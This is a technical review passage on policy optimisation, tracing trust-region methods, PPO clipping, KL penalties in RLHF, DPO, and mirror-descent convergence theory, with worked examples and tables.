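Engstrom and colleagues repeated the trust-region measurements in 2020 and revised one conclusion. With tuned settings, PPO-M also kept the average KL divergence small. Its divergence rose during training, whereas that of standard PPO peaked halfway and then fell. The ratios still exceeded the limit. They thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their initial implementation, but do not say whether it explains the revised conclusion.

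Wang and colleagues counted how often ratios fell outside the clipping band on six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. On three of the tasks, more than 30 per cent of the ratios were outside the band at the end of an update. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on all six, against a nominal limit of 1.2. They also proved that a small gradient step moves an out-of-band ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in that direction. This condition held for 25 to 45 per cent of a million samples, depending on the task.

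Their second theorem shows that the KL divergence can be infinite even if the sampled action's ratio stays in the band. Suppose the batch contains only the opening "left", and an update changes the first-word probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). The ratio for "left" is 1, but the probability of "straight" has fallen from 0.1 to 0, so the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Bounding the ratios of all actions would prevent this, but the objective includes only the ratios of sampled actions.

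Clipping also allows rare actions a smaller absolute increase in probability than common ones. An action with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient stops, while one with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. Wang and colleagues warn that a good action that starts out rare may therefore never become common, a problem that reappeared with the large vocabularies of language models.

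### Clipping or code

Engstrom and colleagues then asked how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from clipping. The standard PPO code included nine changes that the 2017 paper mentioned only in passing or left out, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations, gradually lowering the learning rate and clipping the value network's updates. They added such changes to TRPO to make TRPO+, and removed clipping from PPO to get PPO-NoClip. Each average reward below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

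| Algorithm | Clipping | Code-level changes | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | standard | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | yes | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | no | tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | no | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | no | tuned | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Without the code-level changes, PPO and TRPO performed similarly on the walker and hopper tasks. Adding the changes to either method raised its reward on both tasks and on the humanoid, where TRPO with the changes (TRPO+) earned over a quarter more reward than standard PPO. The 2017 comparison of the two algorithms had therefore partly measured differences in their implementations.

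The case against clipping itself is less complete. Engstrom and colleagues found that removing it lowered the reward on the walker task by about 13 per cent, even though they searched for the best combination of code-level changes for PPO-NoClip and gave PPO the standard one. Wang and colleagues report that training failed on all their tasks when they removed clipping or widened the band to $\epsilon = 0.6$, and they call clipping indispensable.

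The learning rate probably explains much of this disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues tuned it separately for each algorithm, and the best values for PPO-NoClip were roughly four to eight times smaller than those for PPO. These small gradient steps kept the policy close to the old one even without clipping. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) supports this explanation. With a small learning rate, PPO without clipping kept the average KL divergence low on all eight robot tasks tested. Clipping therefore seems to make larger learning rates usable, but how far the policy moves depends on both clipping and the learning rate.

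Another option is to limit the number of gradient steps. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) optimised the unclipped surrogate and stopped each update early according to a condition derived from their analysis. Their method significantly outperformed PPO on many control tasks.

### Attempts to restore a guarantee

Truly PPO, by Wang and colleagues, replaces the flat part of the objective with a KL penalty that pulls the policy back. The penalty applies when the KL divergence in a state exceeds a threshold and the sample's contribution to the objective has improved. Compared with PPO, the method raised average reward late in training by about 25 per cent on the walker and 15 per cent on the hopper, but did slightly worse on the swimmer.

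The proof of monotonic improvement applies to a version of the algorithm that uses the largest KL divergence over all states and TRPO's theoretical coefficient. The experiments used the divergence in sampled states and a coefficient of 5, so, as with TRPO, the theorem does not cover the algorithm that was tested.

*Mirror Learning* (2022) gives another argument, which applies to the clipped objective itself. Suppose the advantages are exact and an update does not lower the clipped objective in any state. The clipped objective is zero for the old policy and never exceeds the unclipped objective, so the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state. The expected return then cannot fall, for the same reason as with an exactly greedy policy. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) accordingly describes PPO as a valid instance of the mirror learning framework, which also gives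 convergence to the optimal return.

This argument requires the condition to hold in every state, regardless of the width of the band or whether the ratios stay inside it. The harmful update in the station example violates the condition because it makes the choice of second word worse after "right". A neural network trained on an average over sampled states can also get worse in some states while improving the average, and its advantages are only estimates.

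In *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023) give a bound based on $\delta$, the largest value of $|(r-1)A|$ over all states and actions. They argue that clipping the ratio is not enough, because a small change in the ratio can matter a great deal when the advantage is large. With exact advantages, the bound subtracts a penalty of $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ from the predicted gain. That gain is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement when the discount factor is above ½.

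### Reliability as the reason for adoption

Practitioners arguably did not choose PPO for its theoretical guarantees. OpenAI presented it in 2017 as a balance between ease of implementation, data efficiency and ease of tuning, though OpenAI also described the objective as a way to do a "Trust Region update". In tests on 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, while ACER, a more complicated method that reuses old data, had the highest in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

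The strongest support comes from Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), who trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, varying over 50 design choices. PPO's objective beat the other policy objectives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. With the best settings for each objective, it still led on the two hardest tasks. Extra KL penalties and constraints helped on only one robot, and Andrychowicz and colleagues conjecture that PPO's objective already enforces a trust region. The audits suggest, more narrowly, that the full PPO implementation keeps the average divergence small when the learning rate is suitable.

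This is good evidence for using PPO on similar tasks, but weaker evidence for using it on new ones. The other settings in the comparison of objectives also started from a configuration close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, found three ways in which standard PPO fails outside the usual robot and Atari benchmarks. Different objectives and policy representations prevented the failures. They warn against treating choices tuned to particular simulators as part of a general algorithm.

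According to OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the new policy can still end up too far from the old one despite clipping, so the accompanying program stops an update when the average KL divergence passes a threshold. The documentation suggests a target KL divergence of 0.01 or 0.05.

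## 2009–2023: the methods reach language models and a second KL term appears

Researchers applied conservative updates to language tasks long before anyone trained a language model with PPO. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) adapted the policy mixtures of 2002, which Langford had helped to invent, to tasks such as labelling words and summarising documents. The methods behind ChatGPT have a different history and were first used on simulated robots. Before they reached ChatGPT, researchers added a penalty that plays no part in the improvement theorems, a KL divergence from a model that stays fixed throughout training.

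### SEARN: conservative mixing for text

Structured prediction means predicting an output with many connected parts, such as a grammatical label for every word in a sentence. SEARN, the algorithm of Daumé and colleagues, makes these decisions one at a time, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. It starts from an initial policy that looks up the correct outputs in the training data and therefore makes nearly perfect choices. New sentences come without correct outputs, so SEARN has to replace this policy with a learned one. It does so gradually:

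1. Run the current policy on the training examples.
2. In each state it reaches, try every action, complete the output with the current policy, and record how much worse each action is than the best one.
3. Train a classifier to pick actions with a low cost.
4. Mix the classifier into the current policy with weight $\alpha$, and repeat.
5. At the end, remove what is left of the initial policy.

If an output has at most $T$ decisions and $\alpha < 1/T$, one round raises the expected loss to at most

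$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; L(\pi_{\text{old}}) + T\alpha\,\ell + \tfrac12 \alpha^2 T^2 c_{\max},$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's average cost and $c_{\max}$ is the expected cost of the worst possible output. The proof largely follows the one for conservative policy iteration. Outputs in which the policy uses the classifier exactly once account for the second term, and the third term assumes the worst whenever the policy uses it twice or more. The number of decisions takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound works without discounting.

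Kakade and Langford's 2002 guarantee was a lower bound on improvement as they moved towards a better policy. Daumé and colleagues state that they instead move away from a good policy, and their guarantee is an upper bound on the added loss. With $\alpha = 1/T^3$ and $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds, the final policy's loss exceeds the initial policy's by at most $2T\ell_{\text{avg}} \ln T + (1+\ln T)\,c_{\max}/T$, where $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $\ell$ over the rounds. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) paraphrases this as "not-much-worse" than the initial policy, provided the classification problems are easy.

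For an output of 20 decisions, the theorem requires a mixing weight of 1/8,000 and about 48,000 rounds. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic. In their experiments, they instead chose each weight and when to stop by testing on held-out data. SEARN also needs a known loss and training examples with correct outputs, neither of which exists for open-ended writing.

### KL control with a pretrained model

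Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from networks that had learned to predict the next note of a melody or the next character in the written code for a molecule. The melodies wandered without a theme. Rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but such rules do not fully define a good melody, and ordinary reinforcement learning would overwrite what the network had learned from real music. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximised

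$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $c$ sets how much the reward counts. This is KL control, with the pretrained network in the place of the passive dynamics.

The KL term rewards both randomness and outputs that are probable under the reference policy. The simplest of the three algorithms that Jaques and colleagues tested left out the reward for randomness, so its best policy always produces the same output, whereas the best policy under the full term remains random. Listeners rated the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the pretrained network's, and more of the generated molecules were valid.

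Jaques and colleagues distinguished their use of the KL divergence from that of Peters and Schulman. They note that in such conservative methods the prior is the policy from the previous iteration, and the objective is still the original reward. Their own prior stayed fixed, and their algorithms were forms of Q-learning with no trust region.

### Learned rewards, first for robots

The other ingredient came from robotics and games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A reward model then learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted the choices:

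$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent probability of preferring the higher-scored option. TRPO trained the simulated robots on the learned reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, though the runs were less stable. An hour of feedback was enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward.

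TRPO's theorem assumes a fixed reward. In Christiano and colleagues' work, the reward changed whenever new comparisons arrived, so an update could improve the policy under one version of the reward and make it worse under the next. They chose policy gradient methods because these work better with a changing reward. The only TRPO setting they adjusted was a bonus for randomness. TRPO normally relies on its trust region to preserve enough exploration, and they warn that this may not be enough when the reward changes.

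Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The policy had moved away from the behaviour on which the reward model was trained. Levine and Abbeel had encountered the same problem with learned models of a robot's movements, and both groups dealt with it by refitting the model as the policy changed. A penalty for leaving the starting policy would have made little sense for these agents, since they began with random behaviour.

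### The recipe for language models

A pretrained language model, by contrast, is worth staying close to. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the learned reward with the fixed reference policy, crediting the KL term to Jaques. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned this into what became the standard recipe:

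1. Train a pretrained model to imitate human-written answers. The result is both the starting point and the reference policy. (Ziegler and colleagues mostly skipped the human-written answers.)
2. Ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model $r$ on their choices.
3. Use PPO to maximise the penalised reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

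The last term, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the new policy to the reference. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the program can apply a separate penalty to each token. With $\beta = 0.02$, a token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 gets a penalty of $0.02 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.014$. A token that has become less likely gets a small reward. The program adds the reward model's score at the last token.

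Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves randomness, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Stiennon and colleagues give the first two reasons as well.

| Year | Task | Parameters | Penalty setting | How often people preferred the result |
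|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | continuing a story in a given style | 774 million | $\beta$ adjusted to reach a KL of 6 or 10 | 86–88% against the original model |
| 2019 | summaries of Reddit posts and news | 774 million | $\beta$ = 0.03 and 0.1 | 96% and 84% against human-written summaries |
| 2020 | summaries of Reddit posts | 1.3 billion | $\beta$ = 0.05 | 61% against human-written summaries |
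| 2022 | following instructions | 175 billion | $\beta$ = 0.02 | 85% against GPT-3 |

The high scores for the 2019 summaries are misleading. The models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made the summaries accurate and quick to check, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their labellers were not judging quality as the researchers had intended. The 2020 result is stronger evidence, because Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and monitored their agreement with the researchers. A supervised model ten times as large scored only 43 per cent on the same test. In 2022, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to requests from its customers, producing the InstructGPT models.

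Ouyang and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight. The model gave poor answers at weights of 0 and 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. PPO also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension. Raising the weight to 2, a hundred times the default, did not restore them, but mixing the original training text into the updates largely did. One likely reason the penalty failed is that it covers only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit changes elsewhere.

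None of the papers offers an improvement theorem, and few of the conditions for guaranteed improvement still held. The reward was a learned estimate. All three groups trained without discounting, which makes the penalty in TRPO's theorem infinite. Ouyang and colleagues call the setting a bandit environment, yet PPO still clipped each token's probability ratio and used a value network to estimate advantages partway through a response.

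The two limits also did not make training stable by themselves. Without the original training text in the mix, all of Ouyang and colleagues' runs on the two smaller models diverged when the learning rate exceeded about 0.000008. Although PPO had been designed partly to let the policy and value networks share parameters, Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate because early value updates could otherwise damage the pretrained policy.

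### People and code

Several people brought the methods from robotics to text. John Schulman, the first author of the TRPO and PPO papers, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that as a doctoral student in Pieter Abbeel's laboratory he worked on a two-armed robot that tied knots, with surgical stitching in mind. He came to think that the methods used on the robot were too fragile, because every demonstration needed so much engineering. Deep learning had just produced good results in computer vision, and he concluded that reinforcement learning was the way to apply it to robots. He wrote the TRPO paper with Abbeel and Levine, who had limited the KL divergence of robot controllers a year earlier.

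Schulman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Christiano, another Berkeley graduate, joined its safety team, which began the work on human preferences and then applied it to summaries. Schulman told Manke that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training. On the podcast Talk RL, he explained that benchmark tasks usually come with a programmed reward, whereas in real use people have to look at what the system did and judge it. He said the quality of these judgements often matters more than details of the algorithm. Schulman and Christiano both co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

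The software and settings carried over too. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2, a version of PPO from OpenAI's Baselines library, and left most of its settings at their defaults. They released their own code for reward modelling and fine-tuning, though only for a small model. InstructGPT used a clipping width of 0.2, the value that had scored best in the 2017 comparison on simulated robots.

### Two anchors in one program

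The recipe therefore uses PPO's clipping to limit how far the policy moves from the old policy, and a KL penalty to limit how far it moves from the reference policy.

| | Limit relative to the old policy | Penalty relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | the policy before the current update | usually the supervised model, fixed throughout |
| Direction of the KL divergence | old policy first | new policy first |
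| Where it enters | the update rule, as a constraint, penalty or clipping | the reward, at every token |
| Purpose | keep the surrogate objective reliable | preserve fluent, varied text and stay where the reward model is valid |
| Effect on the best policy | none | changes it |
| Part of the improvement theorem | yes | no |

InstructGPT trained for about 500 batches, so the first anchor moved about 500 times while the second stayed fixed. The distances allowed from the two anchors also differ greatly. One of the 2019 experiments targeted a KL divergence of 10 over a 24-token continuation, or about 0.4 per token, whereas TRPO usually limited a single update to 0.01 per decision.

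The improvement theorem depends on the new policy's distance from the old policy, which can be large even when the new policy is close to the reference. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and training has already moved the policy to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). An update that returns the policy to the reference reduces the reference penalty to zero, but its divergence from the old policy is 0.84, far more than any normal trust region allows. If the third answer is the good one, the update also undoes most of what the policy has learned.

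The direction of the reference penalty also matters. With the new policy first, the penalty for dropping some of the reference's answers can be small. A policy that always gave the third answer would have a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$, whereas the divergence in the opposite order would be infinite.

### The best policy for whole answers

If each answer counts as a single action, the best policy under the penalised reward has an exact formula, which Ziegler and colleagues already used in 2019:

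$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponential reweighting of KL control, applied to complete answers. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the expected penalised reward $J$. For a given prompt,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

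The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive. $J$ is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Give the three answers from the example rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and set the penalty weight to 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r}$ | Product | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| second | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
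| third | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products sum to 2.79, and dividing by that total gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, the divergence from the reference is 0.32, and $J$ is 1.03. Always giving the third answer would earn the full reward of 2, but $J$ would be only 0.39, lower than the reference's 0.70. With a weight of 0.5 the best probabilities become (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), and with 0.1 the third answer gets almost all the probability. As in KL control, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, so this kind of training can find only answers that the reference policy covers.

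The weights in the recipe were much smaller than 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73 per cent preference, multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. This is less extreme for text than it sounds, because two 40-token summaries differ in probability by the same factor under the reference policy if each token of one is 1.65 times as likely as its counterpart in the other.

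The formula gives the policy that training aims for, but not a safe way to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO with the calculated optimum in a test with a small model and a known reward. After two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, a significant gap remained, but longer training mostly closed it.

An improvement theorem for $J$ would also have to deal with a reward that contains the policy's own probabilities. PPO computes the penalised reward with the old policy and then holds it fixed during the update. Writing $R_{\text{old}}$ for that fixed reward,

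$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}[R_{\text{old}}(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

so the update overstates its gain by $\beta$ times the divergence between the two policies. In the example, a jump from the reference to the third answer alone has a predicted gain of 1.30 and an actual change of −0.31. For short steps and small weights the correction is slight.

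### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. Lowering all three rewards in the example by 2 leaves the best policy unchanged and turns the values of $e^r$ into 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities that each answer is acceptable. If a program draws answers from the reference policy and keeps each one with that probability, 53 per cent of the answers it keeps will be the third one, as in the table.

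On this reading, the penalty is part of the definition of the goal. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They regard this collapse as a flaw in the reward-maximising objective, since language models should produce varied text. They concede that one might want only the best answer for tasks such as translation, but argue that a full distribution still helps to measure the model's uncertainty. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, partly because other methods of bringing a model close to a target distribution get comparable results.

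The equivalence is exact, but it does not describe individual updates, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is little help in choosing $\beta$. It also depends on the explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats PPO's restraint on each step and stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance as implicit KL regularisation, and doubts that the formal result holds for either.

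### DPO: the formula in reverse

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists it among several methods that learn from preferences without necessarily learning a separate reward function. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

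$Z(x)$ is impossible to compute for real text, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO trains the policy to minimise

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

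The best policy in the example gives the third answer 2.65 times its reference probability and the first answer 0.36 times its reference probability. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 2, which equals the difference in the answers' rewards and corresponds to a predicted 88 per cent chance that people prefer the third answer to the first.

DPO keeps the reference policy but has no old policy. It takes ordinary gradient steps on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new answers. Only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves from one update to the next. In one respect DPO needs no trust region, because it has no surrogate objective whose accuracy depends on samples from an old policy.

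The reference policy restrains DPO less than the derivation suggests. If every labeller prefers the same answer in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Coverage is also a problem, because the loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Suppose people compare only the first two answers in the example, and prefer the second 73 per cent of the time. The policies (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), (0.38, 0.62, 0) and (0.05, 0.08, 0.87) all fit the data perfectly, but they give very different probabilities to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

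## 2017–2026: mirror descent, its convergence proofs and moving reference models

TRPO's theorem guarantees that no update lowers the expected reward, but it doesn't establish where the sequence of updates ends. From 2017, theorists addressed that question by treating the KL-limited update as a form of mirror descent, which has its own convergence proofs. Language model researchers later used the same update with the latest policy as the reference instead of a fixed one.

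### TRPO as mirror descent

The convergence proof for mirror descent requires a concave reward, and the expected reward is not concave in a policy's action probabilities. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, avoided this obstacle by changing the variable. The average reward is linear in $\mu(s,a)$, the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Mirror descent on these shares is

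$$\mu_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\mu} \left\{ \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta} D(\mu \,\|\, \mu_k) \right\},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all shares that the transition probabilities allow. If $D$ is the KL divergence over states and actions together, this is Relative Entropy Policy Search with a penalty in place of a limit. If $D$ compares only the action probabilities within each state, the result is close to TRPO. TRPO simplifies the problem further by keeping the old policy's state distribution and advantages. Each state then has a separate problem with an exact solution:

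$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{p} \left\{ \sum_a p(a) A_k(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right\}, \qquad \pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta A_k(s,a)}}{Z_k(s)}.$$

The old policy $\pi_k$ is the current point, its advantages $A_k$ take the place of the gradient, and the KL divergence is the Bregman divergence. The step size $\eta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty weight, and $Z_k(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Kakade's natural gradient gives the same formula when every action in every state has its own parameter.

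Neu and colleagues showed that this exact version of TRPO is the same as an algorithm that Even-Dar and colleagues published in 2009, and that it therefore converges to the optimal policy. They note that this is a much stronger guarantee than the one from 2015. The exact version needs correct advantages in every state, and every update must be solved fully. It also differs from TRPO by using a penalty instead of a limit and by putting the new policy first in the KL divergence. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) describe these two differences as minor in *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*.

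In the station example, one exact update with $\eta = 1$ improves the choice of first word and raises the probability of "left" after "right" from 0.8 to 0.92. The expected score rises from 0.51 to 0.58. An unlimited step would move all the probability to "right left" and raise the expected score to 1. An exact update never makes the second word worse, unlike the harmful update in the original example.

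### Convergence and improvement

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved how fast the exact update converges. They assume a separate softmax parameter for each action in each state, exact advantages, rewards between 0 and 1, and a starting policy that gives all actions equal probability. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, then after $T$ updates

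$$V^* - V_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln |\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta\, T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\, T}.$$

With a step size of at least $(1-\gamma)\ln|\mathcal{A}|$, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 1, out of a largest possible return of 100, the bound is 20,000 updates. It does not depend on the number of states or on coverage, because the natural gradient cancels the weighting by visit frequency that would otherwise slow learning in rarely visited states.

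The proof first shows that every update is an improvement. By the formula for $\pi_{k+1}$, the new policy's expected advantage in state $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \ln Z_k(s)\Big].$$

Both terms are nonnegative, the second because the old policy's average advantage is zero and the exponential function is convex. The performance difference lemma then implies that the new policy performs at least as well as the old one, whichever states the new policy visits.

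The same lemma, applied to an optimal policy $\pi^*$, gives the remaining gap:

$$V^* - V_k = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\eta}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{k+1}) + \ln Z_k(s)\Big],$$

where $d^*$ is the optimal policy's state distribution and the divergences are those in state $s$. When the gaps are added up over $T$ updates, all the KL terms cancel except the first and the last, and the first is at most $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$. The total improvement, which cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, bounds the sum of the $\ln Z_k$ terms. Since the policies only get better, the last gap is no larger than the average.

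This argument holds for every positive step size $\eta$. As $\eta$ grows, the update approaches classical policy iteration, which converges without a trust region when the values are exact. The convergence theorem therefore does not explain why small steps help when training a neural network.

Shani and colleagues dropped the requirement that every update be an improvement. With exact advantages and a shrinking step size, the gap to the optimum falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ updates. If the reward includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, the gap falls in proportion to $1/N$, so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many updates instead of a hundred. The bonus is equivalent to a fixed penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy, and it changes the optimum, as a penalty on divergence from a reference model does. Agarwal and colleagues obtained the $1/N$ rate without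 any bonus, so the exact update is not limited to the slower rate. For problems with such a bonus, *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved a faster rate, linear convergence, in which each update shrinks the error by a constant factor.

With sampled data, Shani and colleagues again need Kakade and Langford's restart distribution and coverage condition. Their bound applies to the best policy found so far and includes an error that more updates cannot remove. To reach the same final error as conservative policy iteration, their method needs a number of samples that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^5$. They conclude that guaranteed improvement at every step may be unnecessary.

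In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) reach a similar conclusion using dynamic programming. They bound the average gap over all updates and recommend keeping the best policy instead of the last one. Following this advice requires identifying the best policy, which noisy test scores make harder.

| Result | Main conditions | Guarantee for one update | Guarantee for the outcome |
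|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO's theorem | exact advantages, theoretical penalty | no loss | none |
| Agarwal and colleagues | exact advantages, separate parameters, uniform start | no loss in any state | last policy's gap shrinks as $1/T$ |
| Geist and colleagues | exact values and updates | none | average gap shrinks as $1/K$ after $K$ updates |
| Shani and colleagues | samples, restarts, coverage | none | best policy's gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, down to an error floor |

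### Whole answers as actions

If a whole answer counts as one action with a fixed score, the mirror-descent update becomes

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}.$$

The score can replace the advantage because subtracting the prompt's value changes only $Z_k$. The surrogate objective is now exact because updates don't change which prompts appear.

But the number of possible actions is enormous. For 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000, $\ln|\mathcal{A}|$ is about 1,151. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained model instead of a uniform policy. They measure its coverage by $C$, the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the pretrained model's probability of giving a best answer. After $k$ exact updates, the gap to the highest possible expected reward is at most $\ln C/(\eta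 k)$. A model that finds a best answer once in a hundred attempts has $\ln C \approx 4.6$.

The difficulty is to make a neural network follow the formula without computing $Z_k(x)$. Gao, Chang and colleagues proposed a solution in *REBEL* (2024). They compare two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt, so that $Z_k$ cancels as it does in DPO, and minimise the squared error

$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] \right)^2.$$

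Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of the reward difference, so its error reaches zero at a finite gap between the two log ratios. It also collects new answers in each round. Gao and colleagues report that REBEL, which uses neither clipping nor a value network, matched and sometimes outperformed methods that are more complex or need more computation in language modelling and image generation.

The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2, two language models released in 2025, used one answer at a time and estimated the normalising term. In the form that Huang and colleagues analyse, the error is

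$$\left( \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - r(x,y) + \bar r_k(x) \right)^2,$$

where $\bar r_k(x)$ is the old policy's mean reward for the prompt. The correct term would be $\ln Z_k(x)/\eta$, which is larger. Huang and colleagues show that this substitution adds a penalty proportional to the square of the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) names the effect in its title.

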